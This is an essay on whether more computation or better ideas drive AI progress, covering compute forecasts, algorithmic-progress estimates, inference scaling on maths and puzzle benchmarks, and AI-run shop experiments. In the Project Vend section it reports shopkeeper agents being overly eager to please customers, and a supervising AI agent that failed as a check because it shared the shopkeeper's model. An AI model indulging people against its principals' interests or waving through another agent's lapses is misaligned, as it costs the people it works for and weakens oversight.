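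Most of Cotra's other estimates were for training a neural network about as large as a brain. They depend on how long the network must run before its work can be scored. A guess at the next word can be scored immediately, but a business plan may take years to score, and the network has to keep running all that time. Her median estimate over all the possibilities was roughly 10^35 operations, about a trillion times what was used to train the largest models of 2020.

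### Five ways to spend 10^35 operations

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, asked what people could build with 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) more computation. He imagined that a Compute Fairy visits the Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory to match. He described five projects that researchers might then complete by the end of 2020.

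OmegaStar is a larger version of AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's neural network had about a tenth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar's would be as large as a human brain, and it would practise about 30,000 games from an online shop before learning to predict text, pictures and video. Kokotajlo hoped that OmegaStar would pick up skills that work across many games, but to transform the world, those skills would also have to work outside games, where there is no score.

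The second project starts with GPT-7, a model with 10^17 parameters that learns from 10^17 pieces of text, sound and video. Copies of the model would work in groups, with some splitting a task into parts and others doing the parts or checking the results. Kokotajlo would run 50,000 of these groups for 100 million jobs each, copy the best ones with changes, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. He assumes six operations per parameter for each word, so this would use up the whole budget if every job produced a single word. He could run fewer generations, but nobody knows how many generations a given ability would take to develop.

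Data may be a tighter limit for GPT-7. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that all public text written by people totals about 300 trillion words and word fragments. That is 0.3% of what GPT-7 needs, so nearly all the rest would have to come from sound and video.

Crystal Nights, named after a short story, repeats evolution in a simulated world, much as some Extropians had proposed. Cotra estimated that this would take 10^41 operations, so Kokotajlo needs a process a million times more efficient than natural evolution. He would start with large-brained animals, reduce the resources that big brains need, and put up monoliths that give food to any creature that solves a puzzle. The monoliths would also help the programmer find clever creatures, unless evolution produced only specialists in those puzzles.

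Skunkworks designs machines by trial and error in simulation, a method that has already produced antennas for a NASA spacecraft. Engineers could make each simulation a million times more detailed and test 1,000 versions of a design in each of 1,000 generations. But if the simulation leaves out something important, the process will select the wrong designs. Kokotajlo himself wasn't sure this project would matter much.

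The last project, Neuromorph, simulates a brain neuron by neuron. By Kokotajlo's figures, a year of simulated life takes at most 10^25 operations. Nobody can scan a brain well enough to copy it, so researchers would fill in the missing details at random and let the result learn as a child does. They could raise 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations, adjusting the details after each generation. The plan assumes that the neuron model includes whatever enables brains to learn, and that researchers can tell a slightly promising brain from a hopeless one.

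Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that transformative AI would appear in this scenario, and said he would give 99% if he went only by his own reasoning. Cotra's median implies a chance of about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that raising that chance from 50% to 80% in her model moves the expected date from around 2050 to around 2040.

He thought it obvious that *some* amount of computation would be enough, because neural networks can approximate any function and a search can look for the right network design. But the approximation theorems only guarantee that a suitable network exists. Training still has to find it, using data somebody has collected or a score somebody has defined. With a finite budget, the search might also end too soon. Kokotajlo later accepted that the trends between model size and performance might not continue that far.

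Nobody has come close to using 10^35 operations to train a model. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Developers had also changed their methods by then, so the abilities of recent models don't show what the ideas of 2020 would have achieved with the same computation.

### Who supplies the general method

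Kokotajlo's optimism has a well-known precedent in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use computation have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Building in such knowledge helps at first, but he thought it eventually holds a program back, because computers keep getting faster. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

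Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's approach in a long 2021 essay, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews. He objected that an amount of computation means little unless you know the method that will use it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict the arrival of AI by asking when computers will use 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thought the same was true of computing steps, and that the builders of a powerful AI would probably use a method nobody yet knew, which might need far less computation than any of Cotra's estimates.

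Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's estimate was useful as a bound. If old methods would work with 10^35 operations, a better method can only reduce the number needed. This reasoning is sound as long as the old methods would work with that many.

Sutton's examples don't fully answer Yudkowsky, because search and learning are themselves algorithms. Somebody had to devise alpha-beta pruning for chess programs, and Google researchers had to devise the transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3. Sutton gives a good reason to prefer algorithms that improve with more computation, but researchers still have to find them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025).

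### Measuring ideas in units of computation

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that they give the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. One way to measure it is to run new programs on old machines and old programs on new machines, as hippke did with chess engines. Johannes Fichte and colleagues did this in 2020 with SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on a computer from 1999 solved about as many problems as early solvers did on a computer from 2019.

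Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, cite that experiment, but used statistics for their own study. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the date, so a later model could do better with the same resources. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

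The formula also shows that more computation reduces error only slightly if the data do not grow. With the constants that DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022, it gives an error of about 2.00 for a model with GPT-3's size and training data. Making the network infinitely large without adding text lowers this only to 1.94. Training that infinite network on a thousand times more text lowers it to about 1.73, close to the floor of 1.69. The formula describes only the methods that researchers fitted it to, and a different method might learn more from the same text.

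Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the eight-month trend and estimated that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more computation would have. The computation used in training grew about a million-fold over the same period. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and the rest to algorithms.

Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the required computation only every two or three years. Over a decade, halving it every two and a half years reduces it by a factor of 16, while halving it every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. This probably helps explain why her original forecast, the 2050s, now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that by 2022 she had moved it to 2040, and that most people who expect current methods to succeed now give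 dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Later estimates of the pace vary widely. In December 2025, Epoch AI researchers used an index that puts many tests of AI on one scale and found somewhat faster progress than Ho and colleagues had. Two months later, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year when improvements after the main training run also count. The article warns that other assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

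MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Developers catching up can learn from the stronger model's answers, so part of this reduction may come from computation that someone else has already done.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by the same factor in large and small projects. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most innovations saved less than half of the computation, and all those tested together made training only about eight times more efficient, compared with the nearly 22 times predicted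 by multiplying their separate effects.

Because this result differed from the factor of 22,000, they compared designs at different sizes. Before the transformer, most language models used the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

| Where they compared the two designs | How many times more computation the LSTM needs |
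|---|---|
| Error of 3.4, which small models reach | 7.9 |
| Error of 2.5, which takes larger models | 29 |
| Typical training computation in 2017 | About 77 |
| Typical training computation in 2023, with a better balance of parameters and data | About 1,300 |

By this estimate, algorithms made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between network size and data. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, because the largest network the researchers trained had 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. They also note that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning.

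Suppose a developer replaces a small computer with a 2023 one and an LSTM with a transformer. If she changes the algorithm first, the transformer is worth about an eightfold increase in computation. If she changes the computer first, it is worth about a 1,300-fold increase. Neither order is more correct, so, as with chess programs, there is no single answer to how much of her progress came from the idea. The answer also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an advanced transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as computation increases, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

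Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could have misled earlier studies. A good algorithm's advantage over its predecessor grows as computing power increases, and an observer could mistake that growing advantage for a steady supply of new algorithms.

The "ideas of 2020" are an important part of Kokotajlo's scenario because an idea's benefit can depend on how much computation is used. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew 63% a year while computation grew 4.1-fold a year, which implies that the advantage is roughly proportional to computation to the power of 0.35. If this continued, a trillion times more computation would multiply the advantage by about 14,000. A trillion-fold speed-up would then be worth about as much to someone with an LSTM as a 70-million-fold speed-up would be to someone with a transformer. Nobody has tested either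 design anywhere near that scale, but the calculation illustrates how the value of a faster machine can depend on an idea from a few years earlier.

Computation can also help researchers find such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment and improve results only in a large one. A researcher with the Compute Fairy's machines could test every proposal at full scale.

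Some of what people call algorithmic progress may consist of better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that the term is a misleading label for all the improvement that more computation doesn't explain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in data and model design between 2019 and 2025 and found that data made the larger difference. They worked at small scale, where the advantage of a design like the transformer is hardest to see.

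### A limit of two, or no limit

Economists can express the dispute about computation and ideas with a production function, the tool that Hanson had recommended to Yudkowsky. A common one is

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r),

where Y is the rate of progress in AI, K is computation and L is research effort. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of computation, and r, which is at most 1, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose that a = 0.5 and L stays at 1, as it would if the supply of researchers never changed. With r = −1 the formula becomes Y = 2K/(K + 1). Progress starts at 1 when K is 1, reaches 1.8 when K is 9, and never gets past 2.

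| r | Y with 1,000 times more computation | Y with a trillion times more | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.998 | 2.000 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 10.4 | 31.4 | 32 |
| 0 (the formula's limit, √K here) | 31.6 | 1 million | None |
| 0.5 | 266 | 250 billion | None |

When r is below zero, each input is indispensable and a fixed amount of research effort caps the rate of progress, but enough computation can produce any rate when r is zero or more.

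The ceiling of 2 also disappears if computation can do the research. If r is −1 and K units of computation can run AI researchers worth K/1,000 units of effort, then with a trillion units of computation, L is about a billion and Y is about two billion. Kokotajlo's projects are attempts to reach this point, so the central disagreement with him is about whether the ideas of 2020 could have produced such researchers.

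In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate r from the computation and staff that leading AI companies had used over about a decade. As computation became cheaper relative to salaries, companies bought more of it per researcher. The size of that shift indicates the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which measures how readily companies replace one with the other. If halving the relative price of computation makes companies double the amount per researcher, σ is 1 and r is 0. Their first estimate of σ was about 2.6, which puts r above zero and removes the ceiling.

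For their second estimate, they counted how many experiments near the size of the best current models a company could afford. Those models had grown so fast that each researcher could run few more of these experiments than before, even though computation had become cheaper. On this measure σ was close to zero, meaning that computation and researchers can hardly replace each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as inconclusive.

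They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the computation, twice the researchers, or both. In the example above, doubling computation alone raises progress by 33% if r is −1, by 41% if r is 0 and by 46% if r is 0.5. A manager could hardly tell these apart by guessing, although more computation can at most double the rate of progress if r is −1 and has no such limit in the other two cases. We can therefore learn little about a trillion-fold change from ordinary changes in budget.

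### When researchers are plentiful and computation is scarce

Most of the published debate is about the opposite case, in which AI systems supply unlimited research effort but computation stays fixed. The question is whether AI could then keep improving itself through better software alone. With a = 0.5, the two inputs have equal weight in the formula, so an r of −1 would again limit progress to twice its present speed.

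Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, finds such low ceilings implausible because an unlimited number of excellent, very fast researchers could design smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from each result. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, thought that only new experiments could settle the question. The growing advantage of transformers is evidence against Davidson's view, because it suggests that the value of some ideas can't be seen in small experiments.

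Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to illustrate how a model's capabilities, C, might depend on the quality of its algorithms, A, and its training computation, T. In the usual formula, C = A × T. In the other, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. With T fixed at 1,000, raising A from 100 to a million increases C from 100,000 to a billion under the first formula, but only to a million under the second. In Kokotajlo's scenario, A is fixed and T grows. Both formulas assume that capabilities then keep growing with T without limit, which nobody has tested over twelve orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large machines because they had large machines. With fixed computation, they might look for different ones.

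They also roughly estimated whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in computation or staff. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, algorithms that are 2.7 times more efficient add about 6.5 points. Improvements get harder to find, so each point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive to sustain an acceleration. Staff at Anthropic reported that its model made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That works out to around 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), less than the 15% needed.

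Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their productivity, but expect the gain per point to rise. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A shortage of training data could be another obstacle, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would only slow such an acceleration.

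METR has tested whether money spent on running AI can replace research effort. In an open contest, programmers try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made this 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each 1% gain had cost about $2,500 in human work, though it called the figure very uncertain. METR then let six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each.

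The AI models found some savings cheaply, but performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The curve Cunningham and colleagues show for this comes from a single run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such a model to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. A trillion times more computation could run many more such models, but if they all have the same limits, they will miss the same savings.

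## Language models given more computation when they are used

Inference computation is the computing that a trained model does to produce an answer or carry out a task. A developer can increase it by letting the model work for longer, without training a better one. This is the closest thing to a real test of Finney's question, because the model stays fixed while the amount of computing changes. However, the amounts are finite, and a trained model starts with far more knowledge than the genie's programmer had.

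A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore does about 2 × 10^11 operations to give a one-token answer, and about 2 × 10^15 if it first generates 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning.

### Reasoning, repeating and searching

The simplest way for a language model to use extra computation is to write out its working. The network does the same limited amount of work for every token, so it can't multiply two very long numbers in one step, but it can write down partial results and continue from them, as people do on paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's o1 model reasoned for seconds, a later research tool for minutes, and an experimental mathematics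 model for hours.

Repeated sampling means running the same model many times on the same question. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With five thousand attempts, the chance is more than 99%. If p = 0, no number of attempts will succeed. But the attempts may not be independent. If the model misreads the question in the same way every time, further attempts add very little to the first.

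A model that can choose any token at each step gives every possible text some tiny probability, so repeated sampling on Finney's instantaneous machine would amount to brute-force search. A real computer can't draw enough samples to have a realistic chance of producing a text whose probability is 10^−30.

Search uses the results of unfinished attempts to decide what to try next. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one complete attempt in 2^10 = 1,024 succeeds, so repeated sampling would write about 10,000 steps before finding the proof. A program that can check each step before going on needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in total. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Google's description of a looser method, "parallel thinking", in which a model explores and combines several possible solutions before it answers.

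### Picking out the right answer

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated sampling helps when a test is available to check each attempt. A language model tried to repair real faults in published software. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it produced at least one working repair for 56%, compared with 43% for the best system limited to a single attempt.

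If every fault had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would have repaired 82% of them and 250 would have repaired nearly all. The model actually repaired far fewer, so it must have had a good chance with some faults and little or none with others. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. If it rose that way between their figures for one and 250 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts would repair about another 17% of the faults.

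These gains depend on a verifier. Suppose the right answer to a question turns up once in a thousand attempts and one particular wrong answer turns up 300 times. A majority vote will choose the wrong answer, and more attempts will only make that more certain. When the same researchers used votes or scoring models to pick answers to mathematics problems, the results stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though further samples kept producing correct answers.

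An imperfect test can also fail, as it did in the experiments on searching too hard against a flawed score. If the test accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, a thousand attempts at p = 0.001 will produce about one right answer and ten wrong answers that pass the test.

Even with a perfect verifier, more attempts eventually stop helping much. Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* rules out the possibility that GPT-5 would solve many more of the problems with 100 more attempts. Even with the runs of many models pooled, Epoch AI thought the share of problems solved at least once would probably level off below 70%.

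A later model scored much higher. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the first three of the set's four tiers. Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the better model probably reached a score that GPT-5 would not have reached with a hundred more attempts.

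Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports this on tasks designed to reveal it. In one task, a model must say how many fruits a person has if she has an apple and an orange, but the prompt also contains irrelevant numbers. Some models were more likely to be distracted by those numbers when they reasoned for longer. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so the problem depends on the task.

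Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for questions about sound that did much worse when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers trained it with rewards for the quality of its reasoning, longer reasoning helped. When they also penalised unnecessary reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

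### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is well suited to repeated attempts because a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* adds that models can learn from their mistakes during training because mathematical answers are right or wrong.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a language model proposes a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The fullest version also runs several agents in parallel under an evolutionary algorithm. This version solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. According to a Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a simple agent that only alternated between writing and checking later solved the same nine, but cost more on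 the hardest.

A count of solved problems shows little about what computation can achieve unless the failures are also known. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that a version of its next model had solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. As Willison (2026) noted, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) records failures as well as successes. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A separate program checked that the model had proved exactly the right statement without adding assumptions.

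OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. In further attempts, often with a larger budget or a different set-up, Astra solved three more. The table lists 61 of the conjectures, leaving out seven unsolved ones that Astra attempted less often.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
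| 74, on colouring networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548, on branching patterns within networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 | – |

Erdős made the first conjecture in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on form such a set, and the largest of the first n is 2^(n−1). Erdős suspected that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough sets, the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

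The extra money clearly helped. Four of the 14 successful attempts cost more than $300, and Astra solved two of the conjectures in only one attempt out of three each. Even the original test had let Astra spend more than intended, because the researchers had calculated its spending at an older model's prices. Its failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each, and it had solved conjecture 1 for $405, a solution the researchers did not count.

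But each extra solution cost much more than the first two. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Together, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each, though some of that paid for solving the same conjectures again.

The 172 failures don't prove that Astra couldn't solve the other 56 conjectures. A model with a 30% chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. But if Astra had the same chance of solving each of the 56, and that chance was above about 1.7% per attempt, it would probably have solved at least one. Many of them must have been much harder for Astra than the ones it solved.

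By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, including Astra's five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that a newer, unreleased OpenAI model had attempted about 4,000 problems in various fields and solved at least 372, or about 9%. Each solution took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by one of OpenAI's public models. Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős conjectures had taken between 5 and 84 hours.

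This suggests that the model had limited the results more than the budget had, but the comparison isn't fair. Astra had to write every proof in Lean, which can take far longer than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on an earlier result that nobody had formalised. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with proofs that a machine could check, and the company did not publish data on its failures. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three of its 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

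Experts have to check answers that come without a formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions for the second round of First Proof, a challenge based on unpublished research problems. A thousand times more computation could produce 39,000 submissions, but it would not increase the number of referees available to review them.

Lean doesn't help choose the problem either. Bloom and Adamczewski point out that mathematicians often find it harder to ask the right question than to answer it, and in their test Erdős and Bloom had already asked the questions.

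### The program around the model

A model does nothing between calls and keeps no record of them. An ordinary program, called a harness, sends the model each input, turns its output into actions, runs any tools and selects how much of the earlier work to include in the next input. The same model can therefore do much better or worse depending on its harness.

One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories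 so that the model can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
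| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Raising Astra's effort setting from low to maximum more than tripled its score in the Standard harness, but the setting hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter harness. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and it cost less to run. On games it solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter harness. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to spend computation working things out again, and may still not recover everything.

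The quality of the model still matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives that model's score in the Standard harness as 7.8%. Tripling that gives about 23%, far below the newer model's 99.9%, so the better harness helped both models but took only the newer one close to a perfect score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, got 99.95% with the company's own harness. If independent testers confirm this, a good harness may make up for more of the difference between models than OpenAI's results suggest.

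People had to write these harnesses, so sceptics about speed can argue that the improvement came from a better program. But the harnesses were fairly general and contained no solutions to particular games. In another test, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote much of the remaining program itself. For a maze game with guards, it built a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what it saw.

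Better reasoning also reduced how much experience Astra needed. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even AI models that solved the games would need much more exploration than people. But it warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity of the real world.

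### Two AI shopkeepers

A shop's success is easy to measure by whether it makes money. But the result takes months to arrive, customers don't follow fixed rules, and a shopkeeper can't always take back a bad offer.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose what to sell, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI testing company, stocked the refrigerator. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When an employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount even though they made up 99% of its customers, the model agreed to stop, but it was offering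 discounts again within days.

Avoiding any of these mistakes would have required little calculation. Anthropic blamed many of them on poor tools and instructions, and thought the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that weeks with losses had become rare. One of the most useful changes was a rule that the shopkeeper must research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Following the rule took more inference computation, but people had decided what the model should use it for.

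Anthropic had less success when it appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. The chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It was a poor check on the shopkeeper because both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. On some nights they exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", which used a lot of computation without producing any sales.

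The newer models also remained naive. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such deals. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Andon Labs tried a larger version in April 2026. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models, $100,000 and a lease on a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the goods and hired human staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna had just over $60,000 of the budget left after about five months. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* instead describes the shop as $62,000 down after four months. In both accounts, the shop wasn't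 making a profit.

The shop would still have lost money if computation had been free. On etailment's figures, it had used up nearly $40,000, so even if the whole AI bill came out of the budget, removing it would have left a loss of nearly $20,000. Luna was charging $48 for a book with a regular price of $25. It also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

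Luna's main weakness as a manager was that it failed to act. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. It had no difficulty recommending dismissal, but did so only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

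A newer model did not remove this limit. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". The models' actual goals may be part of the reason. According to etailment, Andon Labs' founder Lukas Petersson said that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests. An agent strongly inclined to be kind to employees could think a thousand times longer and still approve the day off.

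### Research papers and finished software

Research without a formal test is even harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome on one of the two.

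These two cases show that an agent can write and run all the code for a study without producing research that specialists accept, though two cases are little evidence and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. An agent working on an Erdős problem can keep trying until Lean verifies a proof, but no program can yet check as reliably whether an experiment answers an interesting question. An agent with unlimited attempts would therefore still need specialists to judge its experiments.

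Software has better tests, but passing them is only part of getting a product to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of what faster coding could add. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times faster, everything else takes as long as before, and releases come out 1.3 times as fast. Coding must then have taken about 36% of the original time, because 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3. Even if coding took no time, releases would come out only about 1.56 times as fast. This calculation treats activity as a measure of speed and uses the largest increase found, so the true limit could be quite different. An agent that could also test, review and publish the software would raise the limit. Faster releases still wouldn't guarantee more downloads, which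 depend on whether people want the software and hear about it.
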